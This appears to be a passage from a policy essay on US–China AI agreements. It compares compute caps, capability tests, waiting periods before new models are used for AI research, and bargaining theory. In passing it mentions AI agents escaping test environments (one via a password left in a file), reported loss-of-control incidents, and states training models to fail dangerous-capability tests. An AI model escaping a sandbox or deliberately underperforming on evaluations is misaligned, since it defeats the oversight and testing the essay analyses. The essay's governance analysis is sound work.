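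| Years after the agreement | What 10^25 FLOP is worth at threefold gains | What 10^25 FLOP is worth at sixfold gains | Cap that would hold capability constant at sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

Governments could lower the cap each year, but a lower cap is harder to enforce. A state with 10,000 hidden chips needs 29 days for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. After two years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, it could train an equally capable model in 19 hours.

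MIRI's own thresholds would also become less effective over time. At sixfold annual gains, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in just over two and a half years, and anyone with 16 unmonitored chips could then train it in 18 days. MIRI therefore also wants governments to restrict research into better algorithms and to let monitored runs use only approved methods. Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Gains would probably slow under a strict cap, because researchers could no longer test new ideas in large runs, but nobody knows by how much.

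*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several other treaty proposals, including one with a limit of 10^24 FLOP and one with a limit of 10^25. Under another, member states would meet at least once a year to review the threshold, which would be slow if efficiency improved sixfold between meetings. Researchers also disagree about which training compute to count. A developer might use 6 × 10^24 FLOP for a model's first stage of training and the same amount to teach it to solve problems and operate software. The model would exceed a 10^25 limit only if the second stage counted.

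Some governments may already have set their thresholds too high. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had associated leading models with about 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. GCSP finds thresholds near 10^26 FLOP in South Korea's rules, a Chinese framework and an American draft bill. A rule based on that number alone would miss most of the year's Claude models.

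The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion. He added that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June. Sacks objects that such a low threshold would impose costs on smaller developers and help the richest laboratories.

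*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that Kaplan's disclosure is bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute, because a cluster too small to monitor might soon be dangerous. One reply points out that Anthropic's claim covers only most of its 2026 models, so the largest may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. The disclosure is a serious problem for a cap at 10^26 FLOP and a smaller one for MIRI's cap, which is a hundred times lower but also forbids much more of what companies want to do.

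OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using pretraining loss as a measure. It shows how poorly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and it falls as the model improves, whatever the cause, so better algorithms would not weaken the measure. Each company would promise not to go below a common level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the proposal but notes that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore hold its loss steady and still produce a model much better at hacking.

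### Tested capabilities

A limit on capabilities would require developers to run agreed tests for dangerous skills. If a model scored above a set mark, its developer would have to stop using it, or at least not release it, until the safeguards were good enough. Better algorithms do not weaken such a limit, because it depends on what a model can do, not on how much computing it took to build. Both countries could go on building better translation software and factory robots, as long as their models stayed below the marks for dangerous skills. That may be difficult with general models, which tend to improve at many things at once.

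GCSP finds more agreement between governments on testing models before release than on any other measure. A US executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before releasing it. In China, the Shanghai AI Lab's framework requires tests for extreme risks before release.

Cyber skill is the hard case, because the same ability to find software flaws lets a criminal shut down a hospital, an army disable a rival's radar, and an engineer fix the flaws before either can exploit them. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that by March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, with the hacking ability of a nation-state. Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that Anthropic declined to release Mythos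 to the public because it was too good at finding software flaws. A ban on such models would remove a shared danger, but also a weapon and a means of defense.

The burden would also be unequal. In the British and American cyber tests of July 2026, the top American models averaged 76.2 percent and China's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent. A cap at 50 percent would force American companies to give up 26 points and let Chinese companies gain almost 18. A cap at 30 percent would bind both sides, but the Americans would lose 46 points and the Chinese 2. A cap at 80 percent would bind neither for now. Washington would probably reject a cap at 30 or 50 percent unless it feared a shared catastrophe more than it valued its lead, or Beijing offered something in return.

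A limit on release is easier to accept than a limit on possession. If no company could give the public a model above the threshold, criminals and terrorists would find it harder to get one, and both armies could keep theirs. Chinese companies would still lose more business, because many of them publish their models for anyone to download. The limit would also do little about loss of control, which can happen before release, as it reportedly did in the Hugging Face incident, and it would not affect the models that companies keep unreleased. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 counted three unreleased Anthropic models in the data that Kaplan published. The newest, from November, was well ahead of the company's best released model.

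A limit on capabilities also takes effect late. MIRI argues that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous skills will appear, so developers may find them only after training, when someone could already steal the model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives examples of problems that a short test may miss, such as those that involve swarms of agents, long tasks or memory. A government that wanted to cheat could train its model to fail the test and undo that training later.

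### Field of use

States can also forbid a single application of AI. Presidents Biden and Xi came close to this in Lima on November 16, 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." They also stressed that both countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently.

The statement doesn't limit how capable a model may be or how many chips a country may own, and both armies can keep using AI for drones, intelligence and cyberattacks. Neither country gives up much, since few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war on its own. In the payoff model, m is close to zero for this use and D is enormous, which is why the two countries could agree during a bitter rivalry.

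Even within nuclear forces, the statement is narrow because it does not define human control or provide for any checks. Suppose that one program reports incoming missiles, another recommends retaliation, and the president has six minutes to confirm. If the president confirms, a human will have made the decision, but almost everything the president knew will have come from software.

A general model with no role in the nuclear forces could still affect them. GCSP warns that advanced models could probe nuclear command and control systems. If a model broke into an early-warning network and created a false alarm, humans would still decide whether to launch.

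Governments could add other uses to the list, such as attacks on power grids or the design of pathogens. None of these additions would restrict frontier development, so field of use is the cleanest way to separate the two contests. But it is also the weakest protection against loss of control, because a rule about uses relies on the owner to obey it, and the owner of an escaped AI system no longer decides what the system does.

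### Using AI to automate AI research

Governments could limit the use of AI to automate AI research, which makes every later model more dangerous, instead of forbidding a use that is dangerous in itself. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories, who included Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

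The letter asks for the means to slow down and leaves open whether or when to use them. That may explain why people with different views could sign it, but it also means the letter draws no line on how much automation is too much or what China would have to do. John Schulman, another signatory, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Other critics doubt that anyone will slow down. When Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June, one of them, Giansiracusa, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. The magazine also noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier.

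In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. A November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes requiring a developer that has trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it.

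This rule targets the danger that AI systems will build better AI systems faster than people can check them. On its own, it would not stop the developer from selling the new model or giving it to an army on the first day. Because the rule affects AI development, where a frontier model gives its owner one of the largest advantages, a rival that did not wait could gain a good deal.

A wait delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose each new model takes 120 days of work at today's speed and doubles the speed of research once researchers are allowed to use it.

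| Model | Finished with no wait | Finished with a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| Second | Day 180 | Day 210 |
| Third | Day 210 | Day 270 |
| Fourth | Day 225 | Day 300 |

The three waits before the fourth model add up to 180 days, but the model is only 75 days late. The wait does prevent a sudden runaway. Without it, each model in this example takes half as long as the one before, so any number of further models would be finished by day 240. The wait means researchers never work with a model less than 60 days old, which limits how fast progress can accelerate. Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor is fair in this respect.

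It is doubtful that the wait would provide enough time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the proposal through a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, the 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, whereas Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the automation of nearly all white-collar work would come 3.5 to 5 months later. Lifland's estimates are very uncertain, and they aren't independent of Gould and Bostock's because both come from the same group's modelling.

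Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), interprets the short wait as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep pace with competitors. Gould and Bostock calculate that such a wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), considers it hopelessly inadequate. Even on his optimistic assumption that a runaway would take six more generations of Claude, six waits would total only 84 days. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime.

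The rule would also need to define "significantly greater capabilities". If the threshold were a 10 percent improvement over the previous version, a developer could make five improvements of 4 percent each and end up 22 percent ahead without ever waiting. annawang would prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait. The developer would also register a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor, and the waiting period would start on that date. annawang would let developers continue training during the wait, because otherwise better algorithms would accumulate unused and lead to a larger jump in capabilities when training resumed.

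Auditors would also have to know what a company's AI systems are working on. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. More detailed evidence would be hard to share with a rival state. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers move faster.

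Amodei and Lifland disagree most about China. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many more years than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research at once, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown.

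If the lead is about seven months, the United States could delay by two to four months on its own and stay ahead, though probably only once. A delay long enough to satisfy Lifland would need China's participation. Lifland would also prefer to limit the computing power companies may use for AI research. They could still use the rest of their chips to serve customers, so this limit would restrict commercial competition less than a cap on training would.

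### Deterring a bid for superintelligence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats rather than the laws and treaties used in the other proposals. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They want the United States to compete openly in much of AI by making more advanced chips at home, securing its supply of drones and bringing AI into its armed forces.

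Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat a bid for superintelligence differently. A state that saw its rival close to a decisive advantage, or about to lose control of its system, would have good reason to sabotage the project. It could start with spying and covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hope that the expectation of sabotage will stop either side from trying.

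In the payoff model, a state that pushes alone when m is 12 gains 7. Suppose its rival's sabotage succeeds with probability s. If it succeeds, the project ends before it becomes dangerous and the state loses 10 in ruined equipment. Pushing is then worthwhile only if 7(1 − s) exceeds 10s, so sabotage deters it if the chance of success is above 41 percent. The calculation leaves out the risk that an attack on a data center starts a war.

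Critics reply that the boundary is unclear. The data center that trains next year's commercial model might also train a superintelligence, and open competition in chips gives both countries more of the computing power such a project needs. David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence requires red lines that both sides understand in advance. Roussel and colleagues, who favor a moratorium on superintelligence, acknowledge that the term has no agreed definition.

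Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give most weight to what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. That is a more specific place to draw the line, but Amodei describes AI's role in building its successors as a broad spectrum, from routine coding help to full autonomy. A state would have to guess from outside where its rival was on that spectrum, and a wrong guess could lead it to act too late or to attack an ordinary commercial project.

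### How the four lines compare

The lines that interfere least with near-term competition also tend to cover the least danger. A waiting period before a new model can be used for AI research looks like the best compromise, because armies and customers could still use the model at once. But it would do much for safety only if it were long and both countries observed it. Governments could also use more than one line. MIRI combines a cap on compute with limits on research, and GCSP describes a proposal that would count a model as frontier only if it had both high training compute and exceptional capabilities. Requiring both is a mistake if models trained with little compute can be dangerous. Covering any model that met either condition would be safer.

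| Line | What the rule forbids | Competition it leaves free | Shared risk it covers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Training runs above a set number of FLOP | Uses of existing models and small specialized ones | Most dangers from larger future models | Better algorithms erode the cap, and a lower cap is harder to check |
| Tested capabilities | Having or releasing models that score too high on dangerous skills | Improvement in other skills, and military use if the rule covers only release | The dangers that the tests measure | Tests come after training and can miss skills, and a cyber limit costs the leader more |
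| Field of use | One application, such as letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | Nearly all of it, including frontier development | Misuse or accidents in that application | It does not restrain a system that its owner no longer controls |
| Automated AI research | Using a much stronger new model to build its successors until a wait is over | Sales and military use of the new model | Progress too fast for people to control | Short waits buy little time, and outsiders cannot easily see what a company's models work on |

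## Sharing safety knowledge with a rival

Governments that cannot agree on a limit could still help each other make their AI systems safer. The United States might tell China how an agent escaped a test environment, or how to train agents that do not try to escape. It would have a reason to help, because an escaped Chinese system could harm Americans too. But such help is hard to separate from competition, because methods that make a model safer often make it more useful, and a state that trusts its systems more may put them into service sooner.

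### Why safer models are often better ones

Suppose an AI agent plans supply deliveries in ten steps, each with its own instruction, and misreading any one of them ruins the plan. If the agent follows each instruction correctly 90 percent of the time, it gets about 35 percent of its plans right. If a new training method raises its accuracy on each instruction to 99 percent, the agent gets about 90 percent of its plans right. The method's inventors may have wanted only to stop agents from doing things nobody asked for, but an army or a delivery company would value it just as much.

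Some safety work has no such side effect. A model that refuses to design a pathogen is safer than one that agrees, but no better at guiding drones or selling software.

Other safety work helps a rival only indirectly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings, so that developers can check whether it is safe. RAND notes that discoveries in this field have in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These designs are no safer, but they help developers who are short of chips, such as Chinese developers under American export controls.

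### When better safety raises the total risk

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) work out when greater confidence cancels the benefit of a safer technology. In their model, two states race to deploy a technology that gives a decisive advantage to the first to succeed. Each state's knowledge starts at level 1 or 2 and may rise by a level each round. At level 3, a state can deploy the technology safely.

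Until then, a state at level 2 can choose each round to wait, deploy the strongest version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The strongest version gives the best chance of winning but the greatest risk of a disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which the paper calls enmity. Since e is below 1, each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

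Safety research makes the strongest version less dangerous. If the states keep deploying the same version, the total risk falls. But they may have chosen the weaker version only because the strongest was too dangerous, and a modest improvement may persuade them to switch. The total risk then rises, unless the improvement makes the strongest version about as safe as the weaker one.

The paper's formulas and chart settings give these results for two rivals at level 2. The weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it.

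| Danger of the strongest version at each use | Chance that the race ends in disaster if e is 0.3 | Chance that the race ends in disaster if e is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9% (both use the weaker version) | 26% (both use the strongest) |
| 15% | 16% (both use the strongest) | 16% (both use the strongest) |
| 7% | 7% (both use the strongest) | 7% (both use the strongest) |

If e is 0.3, research that cuts the danger from 25 to 15 percent nearly doubles the total risk. The danger has to fall below about 8 percent before the research does any good. If e is 0.6, both rivals use the strongest version from the start, so every improvement helps. (Stafford and colleagues always count the least dangerous stable outcome. With e at 0.3 and the danger at 25 percent, a race with the strongest version is stable too.)

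Safety knowledge is therefore most likely to help when the rivals are bitter enemies, but that is also when they are least willing to share it. Between milder rivals, a safety method that removes only some of the danger could lead them to use a technology they had been holding back. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major armies had not fielded because they feared killing civilians or escalating a crisis by accident. They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share a safety method until it removes most of the danger, or make a less powerful version of the technology safer so that states will choose that one.

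The spillover model behaves in the same way. With m at 3, b at 5, D at 100, q1 at 10 percent and q2 at 20 percent, both states hold back. Suppose a shared safety method reduces q1 to 6 percent and q2 to 12 percent. The payoff from pushing against a restrained rival rises from −2 to 5 + 3 − 6, or 2. The game becomes chicken, in which one state pushes and the other holds back, and the risk of catastrophe rises from zero to 6 percent.

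The effect of sharing also depends on how far behind the recipient is. In a hostile race, a laggard whose technology works fairly well but is poorly understood has a reason to use it despite the risk. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, and the total risk may fall. A laggard too far behind to compete is less dangerous, and help could bring it into the race. China's models are only months behind the American ones, so China looks more like the first kind of laggard.

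The model assumes that both states know how dangerous the technology is, which is optimistic for AI. If e is 0.3 and the rivals believe the danger is 15 percent when it is really 25 percent, they deploy the strongest version and face a 26 percent chance of disaster. A safety method that works less well than it seems to would therefore be worse than no method at all.

### Which subjects are safe to discuss

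In January 2025, RAND said that American officials should discuss how to manage AI with China but be wary of sharing technical methods. Suitable topics include frameworks for managing risk, when a model's behavior should cause alarm, and how to run a government safety institute. Talks on these subjects reveal few technical secrets and let experts get to know each other before a crisis. The United States might also learn about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it and American officials had not settled on how to do it.

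RAND accepts that China's researchers are good enough to discover most American safety methods themselves, but argues that withholding those methods could still matter if it preserves a lead of even a few months, especially if progress speeds up, as it since has. This argument is sound for technological competition. But during those months Chinese developers would be running less safe systems, and RAND's own case for engagement is that unsafe systems anywhere concern the United States.

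*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is more open to technical work. It rates four areas by whether cooperation might improve the most capable AI systems worldwide, strengthen the rival in particular, expose other national secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm.

| Area | Improves frontier AI | Strengthens the rival | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
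|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as common safety standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification, such as ways to check how much computing a training run used | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations, such as tests for dangerous skills | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and research software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

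Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. Verification is the next safest, since a device that proves how much computing a company used doesn't improve the company's models. However, a partner might hide a backdoor in the device and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose reducing that risk by publishing the code and paying people to find flaws in it.

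RAND's boundary would exclude research on verification because it is highly technical, even though it helps a rival less than many projects that sound less technical. A better test is whether the knowledge changes what a model can do.

The ratings are Bucknall and colleagues' judgments, and they cover only the risks of cooperation, leaving the benefits to later work. They also omit training methods that keep a model under control. Those methods might do more than any standard to prevent a shared catastrophe, and protocols may look safe to cooperate on partly because they accomplish less.

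### An incident report, a test and a training method

An incident report is the least dangerous of these to share. Suppose an American company reports that one of its agents escaped from a test by using a password left in a file. Chinese developers would learn that agents can do this and that they should search their own test environments for passwords. They would learn almost nothing about how to build the agent. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and which incidents are serious enough to report.

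The report becomes more sensitive if the agent escaped through a software flaw that nobody knew about. A rival could use the flaw until someone fixed it, so the company should fix it before sharing the report. The rival would also learn how good the American model is at hacking. In the model presented in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), states compete less when such news shows they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when it shows they are close.

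Sharing an evaluation method reveals more, because a rival can use it to improve its own model. A test for hacking skill consists of tasks, a way to score them and instructions for getting the model to do its best. The rival can train its model on the tasks and use the score to measure progress. The instructions may help immediately. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the phrase into some reasoning models. If a rival's model solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks with ordinary instructions and 50 with the American ones, the instructions let it solve 20 more tasks without any training.

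Tests in sensitive fields also reveal what the country sharing them knows. A rival given a test of an AI model's biological weapons knowledge, written by government scientists, would learn which steps those scientists consider hardest. This is a problem for Knight and Singer's proposal that the two governments share their methods for finding risks but not their findings, since the methods may be what a rival most wants. Governments could start with tests for false or biased answers, which contain little that an army could use. Early trials suggest that secure computing environments can also run a test without revealing its questions.

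A training technique is the most dangerous kind of safety knowledge to share, because it gives a rival a general way to make models do what their owner wants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that get higher ratings. Raters can reward honesty and caution, but they can equally reward obedience to a military commander or, in RAND's example, loyalty to Communist Party ideology.

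RLHF is already public, so the United States would lose nothing by explaining it now. The difficult decisions are about whether to share its unpublished successors. Even with those, a government controls only part of what researchers share. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American work on AI safety since 2017.

### The locks on American nuclear weapons

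During the Cold War, the United States shared a safety technology with its main enemy. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters a code. American engineers developed it because the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, where an officer or a thief might have been able to use one without the president's permission. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could make weapons both safer and readier for use, and put readiness first. President Kennedy decided otherwise, and his order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 6, 1962), committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those with American forces.

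In the early 1960s, Washington also gave Moscow the basic designs of the locks. Bucknall and colleagues name the simplicity of the early locks as one reason for the decision, since Washington could explain them without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The other reason was that both governments could see the benefit of preventing accidental escalation. An unauthorized Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so a lock on a Soviet missile protected Americans too.

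The United States did not offer every country the same help. RAND reports that American officials hesitated over Pakistan because they feared that better control over its weapons would encourage it to keep them at higher readiness, which could raise the overall risk. The same effect appears in Stafford and colleagues' model.

A lack of earlier contact between experts also impeded cooperation with Pakistan and China, according to RAND. American and Soviet specialists already knew each other, whereas US–China nuclear cooperation began only after the political opening of the early 1970s, as Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. Contacts can also be lost. The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security center outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear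 security, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. Experts from both countries still met at the center in July 2026.

### How far an alignment method resembles a lock

An alignment method is a way to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Like a nuclear lock, it guards against an outcome neither rival wants, so each side benefits if the other uses a good one.

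The resemblance is weaker in the engineering. The early lock was a separate part, so an American could describe it without describing the warhead. A training method shapes the whole model, so explaining it reveals part of how to build a capable one. The lock also added nothing to a bomb's power or range, and the Joint Chiefs thought it made the weapon less ready for war. But a method that makes an AI agent follow instructions reliably can improve its work in every military and commercial use.

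A lock is also much easier to test than an alignment method. An engineer can enter the wrong code and see whether the weapon stays locked. A developer can test an alignment method on today's models, but those tests may not show how it will work on far more capable ones. The United States could not be sure that the method it shared worked, and a rival that received it could become overconfident.

The precedent therefore fits only some AI safety measures. It fits standards for protecting a model's files from theft well, because they control who can use the model without making it more capable. Two governments could also agree on these standards while keeping their own security arrangements secret. Brundage and Werner suggest that the United States repair flaws in open-source software on a large scale, which would protect both countries without teaching a rival how to build anything. But neither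 measure would control a model that its own developers had trained badly.

The knowledge most valuable against that danger is also the most useful to a competitor, so a state that shares it may want something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyzes a pact in which the laggard gives up a risky technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. Under such a pact, the United States could offer China advances in medical AI, for example, and keep its most sensitive training methods to itself. The pact can sometimes enforce itself, because a laggard that resumed the forbidden work would lose access to later discoveries.

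## Linking issues or keeping them apart: bargaining theory and past cases

Trading medical AI for restraint is one form of issue linkage, which can help rivals reach an agreement and keep it. Linkage can also bring disputes over chips or Taiwan into talks about preventing a catastrophe, which is why MacCarthy and Schonander want to leave export controls out of those talks.

### Trading concessions

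Tollison and Willett observed in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (1979) that most of the well-known linkages of the 1970s looked like attempts to turn power over one issue into gains on others. They argued that linkage can also benefit both sides, as trade does. Suppose the United States wants Chinese reports on AI accidents, and China wants access to American medical AI. Each concession would be worth 6 to the side receiving it and a loss of 2 to the side making it. Neither government would make its concession for nothing, but each would gain 4 overall from an exchange.

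Linking issues can also help when countries care about relative gains. If each country subtracts 0.7 of the other's gain from its own, the United States would refuse the testing standard, which is worth 5 to it and 8 to China, for a net score of 5 − 5.6 = −0.6. China would likewise refuse a rule on protecting AI models from theft that is worth 8 to the United States and 5 to China. Together the two deals are worth 13 to each country, for a net score of 13 − 9.1 = 3.9, so both would accept the package.

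Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, showed that adding an issue can create room for agreement, shrink it or remove it. Suppose China will accept the testing standard only if the United States also relaxes its chip controls, which would be worth 6 to China and −9 to the United States. The package is then worth 5 − 9, or −4, to the United States. It refuses even if it doesn't care about relative gains, and both countries lose the testing standard.

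The best statistical evidence comes from military alliances. *Does Issue Linkage Work* (Poast 2012) compared successful and failed negotiations over European alliances between 1860 and 1945, and found that offers to include trade made agreement substantially more likely. Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, puts the increase at 36 percentage points. It also looks at buffer states, which lie between two powers that have recently fought each other. Buffer states whose alliances included trade suffered fewer invasions, and their allies took advantage of them less often.

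This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from would-be allies, who already wanted to help each other and only needed to settle the terms. The United States and China would instead be using linkage to restrain each other.

### Putting more at stake

No court can force a great power to keep a promise, so an agreement between great powers lasts only if each does better by keeping it. Let δ be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. A state that cheats gains once, then loses L every year after the agreement collapses. Weighted by δ, those losses add up to δL + δ²L + δ³L + …, or δL/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.8, the total is 4L, so the agreement holds if the one-time gain from cheating is no more than four times the yearly loss.

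Suppose the two countries are considering a limit on frontier development and another on military AI. The military limit is harder to keep because cheating on it brings a large advantage and the agreement brings little benefit each year.

| Agreement | Temptation to cheat | Yearly loss from collapse | Four times the loss | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier limit alone | 10 | 5 | 20 | Yes |
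| Military limit alone | 12 | 1 | 4 | No |
| Both, linked | 22 | 6 | 24 | Yes |
| Both, linked, with a military temptation of 20 | 30 | 6 | 24 | No |

When the two limits are linked, cheating on either one ends both. A state that means to cheat will therefore cheat on both at once, so the table adds the temptations as well as the losses. The loss from cheating exceeds the temptation by 10 for the frontier limit but falls 8 short of it for the military limit. Together, the losses exceed the temptations by 2, so linkage allows the military limit to hold. If the military temptation rises to 20, linkage makes the frontier limit fail, though it would have held alone.

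Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out this logic for companies that compete in several markets. Two airlines may keep fares high on a route where undercutting is tempting, because an airline that cuts its fare there could face a price war on every route they share. Linking identical markets doesn't help, because neither has spare enforcement that the other needs. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, gives an example with unequal markets, where firms can collude in one if δ, the weight they give to future profits, is at least 0.5 and in the other if it is at least 0.71. If they link the two, 0.62 is enough for both.

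Even when linkage works, it makes the frontier limit more fragile. On its own, that limit could survive a doubling of the temptation to cheat, from 10 to 20. Once it is linked to the military limit, the pair can withstand an increase of only 2. If a better algorithm raised the temptation to cheat at the frontier from 10 to 13, the frontier limit alone would still hold, but the linked pair would fail because the combined temptation would be 25 and the pair can withstand only 24.

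A fall in δ can have the same effect. When δ is 0.75, the factor is 3, so the frontier limit holds alone (10 against 15) but the linked pair fails (22 against 18). A government would have a low δ if it expected to lose office soon, or if it thought an AI breakthrough would settle the contest within a few years.

The effect of linking the limits therefore depends heavily on whether states have a choice. If they do, they will link the limits when that helps, which can add to what they agree on, and otherwise keep only the frontier limit. But they may have no choice, because the same chips train frontier models and run targeting software, or because a legislature insists on tying the two limits together. They may then lose the frontier limit, the one agreement that would have lasted.

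Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, adds that linking independent issues only moves enforcement from one to the other. In Limão's model, governments that link trade to the environment can get stricter environmental rules, but only by accepting higher tariffs. Likewise, two governments that already had the strictest frontier cap they could enforce might have to loosen it to enforce a military limit.

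In *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, Giancarlo Spagnolo agrees about independent issues but finds that linkage works differently when issues are related. If one agreement can partly replace another, losing both does more harm than the two separate losses combined, so linkage is more effective. If each agreement makes the other more valuable, losing the second does less harm once the first is gone. Limits on frontier and military AI may well be the second kind, since a limit on today's military systems is worth less if a frontier race keeps producing better ones. If the harm from losing both is 5 a year instead of 6, four times that is 20, which is less than the temptation of 22, so the linked pair fails. Spagnolo suggests that governments in this position assign the issues to separate, independent agencies.

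Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021), in *Multigame contact and cooperation*, tested the theory on 436 students in Lausanne. Each student played two prisoner's dilemmas side by side for several rounds, either with the same partner in both games or with a different partner in each. Cheating a cooperative partner gained a player 81 extra points in the hard game and 9 in the easy one. If cooperation collapsed, players lost 75 points a round in either game. In one version, the games had a 50 percent chance of continuing after each round from the third onward, so players could then expect one more round on average. In theory, cooperation in the hard game then fails on its own, because the 81 points gained by cheating exceed the expected loss of 75. Cooperation can hold in both games if the players link them, because cheating in both gains 90 points but leads to an expected loss of 150.

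Students with one partner cooperated no more on average than students with two, but they did link the games. In the 50 percent version, students who had cooperated in both games and were then cheated in only one responded by cheating in both 25 percent of the time if they had one partner and 15 percent if they had two. Some pairs cooperated fully and others not at all, and the effects roughly cancelled out. Governments have more time and better advice than students, but their problem is harder, because the students knew every payoff and saw every move.

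### How quarrels spread

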